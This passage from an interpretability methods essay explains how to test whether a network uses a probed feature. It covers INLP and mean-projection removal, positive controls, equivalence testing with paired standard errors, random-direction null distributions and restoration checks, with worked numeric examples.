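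Many random draws showed that the probe's direction was special, but the feature was still present after that direction was removed. A new probe, trained after the removal, read bracket depth in the transformer's first layer with 100% accuracy, as before, and parity in Mamba's last layer with 98.8% accuracy, against 98.7% before. Probe accuracy changed by no more than 0.02 in 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and seed. New probes also succeeded after Jiang removed every direction that the first probe used.

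Deleting one direction reduced above-chance accuracy by nearly a third on bracket depth but by only 0 to 4.9% on parity and S₃. However, an appendix gives parity losses of 19% in Mamba and 32% in the transformer, and Jiang does not explain the difference. If the larger figures are correct, the deletion had more effect on parity than the smaller ones suggest, but the finding that new probes recovered parity is unaffected.

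Jiang then used INLP to delete one direction at a time until a new probe fell to chance or 100 of the 128 directions were gone. These are averages over four seeds, and the losses are percentages of the accuracy above chance:

| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (chance) | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6 (50) | 94.5 | 0.1 |
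| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2 (50) | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 51.7 (50) | 97.2 | 0.0 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 85.9 (50) | 96.5 | 0.0 |
| S₃, transformer | 96 | 19.4 (16.7) | 96.8 | 3.9 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 31.4 (9.1) | 93.2 | 58.6 |

For bracket depth, the comparison is clearer at 32 directions, where the transformer lost 83% with the probe's directions and 4% with random ones.

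In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and architecture, some runs reached the limit before the probe's accuracy fell to chance. This hardly matters when the loss is large, because Jiang can treat that loss as a lower bound on the loss from complete removal. But a small loss after the same incomplete removal would be weak evidence that the model doesn't use the feature.

### How far the argument reaches

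Jiang argues that deleting one direction tests whether the network is fragile to that deletion, and that neither a large drop nor a near-zero drop shows whether the network needs the feature. The argument holds for near-zero drops, but a large drop can still show that the network uses the feature. In Jiang's example of a label stored twice, a head that fails when the first coordinate is deleted must have been reading the label there, even though the second copy survives.

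Removing one direction taken from a probe's weights can leave a copy of the feature behind, but some other directions remove every copy. With h = (y, y), the difference between the average representations of the two labels points along (1, 1). Projecting out that direction, which is called mean projection, turns (y, y) into (0, 0) and deletes both copies. More generally, the weights of a least-squares probe are proportional to the inverse covariance matrix times the difference between the class averages, so the weights are zero once the averages are equal. For a feature with two labels, mean projection makes them equal by removing one direction. Some of the 66 or more directions that Jiang removed for parity may therefore reflect how slowly INLP works, not how many copies the network held.

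The BERT experiments by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues support this, since mean projection removed the fine-grained tags nearly as well with 45 directions as INLP did with 765.

Jiang's networks are small, and in the main experiments the feature is the answer to the task, which the network must represent by its last layer. The experiments therefore work like positive controls. They show that deleting one direction can miss a feature the model certainly needs, but they don't measure how often it would miss an ordinary one.

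*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tested whether larger language models need the information about an earlier skill that a sparse probe could read at an equals sign. Replacing up to 256 of the most informative coordinates with their averages left accuracy on that skill unchanged in all 32 cases. This removes far more than one direction, but a new probe might still find the information in the remaining coordinates. Even if it couldn't, later layers might get the information from other tokens.

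One of Jiang's runs shows that a failed probe is not conclusive either. In one Mamba network, removing 23 directions reduced a new parity probe's accuracy to 51.4%, yet the network still solved the task. The directions were removed at the last layer, where probably only a normalisation step and a linear output remained. That head would itself be close to a linear probe, so the fitted probe probably missed something the head could use.

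### The positive control and the margin

Claiming that a model does not use a feature first requires a positive control, which shows that the test can detect a feature the model does use. In the inference study, removing the answer itself barely affected one model, so the null results for that model's other features were weak evidence that it did not use them.

The control should resemble the feature in layer, number of directions and, if possible, size of effect. Eftekharizadeh's search for important components passed a control with a strong effect, where 24 of 476 components accounted for 91% of the effect, but the same kind of search failed its sensitivity check for the weaker effect under study. Researchers can make a weaker control by subtracting just enough of a needed feature's projection to cause a loss about as small as the smallest effect they care about.

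*Amnesic Probing* contains a possible control for its null result on phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues also removed another two-label feature, the distinction between determiners and all other words. Accuracy on hidden words fell by 5.94 points, while random removals reduced it by less than one point. However, they ran INLP for 60 rounds, nominally removing 120 directions, compared with 35 and 52 for phrase boundaries.

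Next, researchers must decide what size of effect is too small to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, recommends choosing and justifying this threshold before seeing the data. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), for example, set its threshold at 2% because its controls with a true effect of zero gave values of up to 1.44% after allowing for error, and its weakest real effect was 5.93%. These percentages are relative to the model's capacity to show an effect, and the study notes that the test is uninformative when that capacity is near zero.

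Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model with 94% accuracy does not use the feature that encodes whether a word starts a phrase. Removing a comparable feature that the model relies on lowers accuracy by 6 points. The researcher decides in advance that a change of less than 1 point in either direction is negligible.

### Removing the feature until a new probe fails

The researcher then removes the feature and trains a new probe to see whether any of it remains. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, developed a related check with probes trained on separate data before the intervention. *Completeness* measures how fully the intervention changed the feature, and *selectivity* measures how little it changed other features. For a removal, completeness is

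1 − [k/(k − 1)] × D,

where k is the number of labels and D is the total variation distance between the probe's predicted probabilities and equal probabilities for every label. If a probe for two labels still gives 80% and 20%, D is 0.3 and completeness is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

A probe trained after the intervention is a stricter check, because it can adapt to whatever remains of the feature. It may be too strict, since it can detect a copy that the frozen head never uses. Canby and colleagues make a similar objection to tests that retrain the model, because the question is what the existing model uses. But if a copy survives and accuracy doesn't fall, the researcher can't tell whether the head uses that copy or doesn't use the feature at all.

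In the example, 59% of words do not start a phrase, so the new probe's score of 59.3% is about what it would get by always guessing "no". The researcher should also try a non-linear probe, and probes on later layers in case the network rebuilds the feature. These checks can't be exhaustive. Jiang cites an attempt to remove non-linear information that worked against one kind of non-linear probe but not another. A linear removal can at most support a claim about linear traces of the feature at the layers tested.

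### Showing that the effect is small enough

A non-significant drop doesn't establish that the effect is small. An *equivalence test* assumes that the effect is at least as large as the margin, rather than zero, and checks whether the data rule this out. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) describes the standard version, which uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the effect is below the upper margin, and the other whether it is above the lower margin. Both pass at the 0.05 level exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margins.

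If the example compared two separate sets of 1,000 items, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.75, or 1.06 points. The 90% interval would extend 1.75 points either side of the estimate, so even an observed drop of zero couldn't establish equivalence within 1 point.

Testing the intact and altered models on the same items is much more precise, because only items whose correctness changes contribute to the difference. If r of n items go from right to wrong and w go from wrong to right, the drop is (r − w)/n, with a standard error of

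√[r + w − (r − w)²/n] / n.

Suppose r is 12 and w is 8. The drop is 0.4 points, with a standard error of 0.45 points and a 90% interval from a gain of 0.34 to a loss of 1.14. McNemar's test gives p = 0.50, but this does not show that the feature is irrelevant, because the data do not rule out a loss of more than 1 point.

With 4,000 items and the same rates of change, the standard error is 0.22 points and the interval runs from a loss of 0.03 to 0.77 points, so the effect is now within the margin. The interval also excludes zero, which is some evidence of a small loss, but a real effect can still be negligible by a standard set in advance.

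Experimenters should also plan the number of items. If the true effect is zero and 2% of items change, an experiment needs about 1,700 items with pairing, or 9,700 in each set without it, to have an 80% chance of passing.

Rerunning the model on the same items does not replace testing it on more items. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compared three runs and found two conditions equivalent within 5 points, but the runs differed only because of variation on the server. The paper therefore calls its result suggestive and recommends a paired test on its 5,000 individual items.

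Some researchers report the tightest margin their data support instead of choosing one. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this to remove the researcher's choice. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) also reports such margins but argues that they only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand which effects would be negligible. The tightest margin in the example is 0.77 points, which is worth reporting alongside the verdict on the 1-point margin.

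Even an effect of exactly zero may not mean that a feature is unused. When Eftekharizadeh intervened on one model, 1,126 of 1,164 measured effects on its written explanations were exactly zero. The model always chose its most likely next word, so the text stayed the same unless the intervention changed which word ranked first. Measuring the word probabilities can reveal effects too small to change the text.

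### The feature's place among random draws

The last step is to report where the feature falls in the null distribution. Suppose that 99 random removals of the same rank lower accuracy by 0.3 points on average, and that 30 of them do at least as much damage as removing the feature. The empirical p-value is 31/100, or 0.31, so the feature's effect is small and not unusual for a random removal.

Neither result guarantees the other. Removing a feature might lower the score by 0.5 points and still lower it more than every random removal does, in which case the model probably uses the feature a little. And if random removals lower the score by 20 points, removing the feature could have a similar effect, which would be far outside the margin.

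Noise from test items also widens the null distribution, which makes a used feature harder to distinguish from random directions. Suppose removing a feature truly lowers the score by 1 point, while removing random directions lowers it by 0.3 on average, with a true standard deviation of 0.1. If testing on 1,000 items adds independent noise to each draw with a standard deviation of 0.45 points, the random results have a standard deviation of about 0.46. The feature's effect is then only 1.5 standard deviations above their average. With 10,000 items, it would be about four above.

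### Putting the information back

For the restoration check in *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues attached 32 numbers representing the true label to each altered representation, then retrained the final layer. For named entities, accuracy had fallen from 94.00% to 83.14% after removal, and it rose to 96.06% in the restoration check.

If accuracy does not return after retraining, the removal probably destroyed other information that the model needs. If it does, the retrained layer has enough information to do the task, but the original layer may not have relied on the feature. Removing phrase starts did not lower accuracy, yet adding their labels raised it from 94.21% to 96.96%.

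Retraining can also repair damage unrelated to the feature. After Dobrzeniecka and colleagues used INLP to remove dependency labels, the frozen head scored 8.74%, while a retrained layer given the labels scored 87.06%. The labels can't explain most of this gain, because adding them gave only 20.46% in the earlier experiment, where removal had reduced every representation to zeros. The altered representations must therefore have kept a lot of information that the frozen head could no longer use. Retraining once without labels and once with scrambled labels would help separate the effect of the labels from that of retraining.

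Another version restores the original activity instead of the label. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) points out that this shows that the damage is reversible at that location, but not what information the restored component carries. Neither version can directly support a null result, because a null result leaves no damage to undo. Both are more useful for the positive control, where the drop has to come from removing the feature the researcher meant to remove.

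### When a null result is still useful

Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed test supports only the verdict "not established", because the model might use the feature through an untested route. The counterargument is that no experiment can test every route, and a null result from a sensitive test should still change what we believe.

Suppose that before the experiment there is a 50% chance that the network uses a feature, and that the test wrongly reports 5% of unused features as used. If the test detects 90% of used features, a null result lowers that chance to 0.10/(0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%. If the test detects only 20%, a null result lowers the chance only to about 46%. The calculation depends on the detection rate for features like the one being tested, and a single positive control gives only a rough indication of that rate.

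The kind of intervention affects that rate. Canby and colleagues compared methods on BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs. Methods that removed the subject's number were much less reliable than methods that switched it between singular and plural, and the more reliable methods had larger effects on BERT's behaviour. A null result is therefore more convincing if changing the feature's value also has no effect. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same reliability measures to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the check is practical for models much larger than BERT.

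Some decisions don't require a claim about the feature. An engineer who wants to delete a particular direction to simplify a model only needs to know whether performance stays within the margin without it. Copies of the feature elsewhere in the model don't matter for that purpose, so removing the single direction is the right test.
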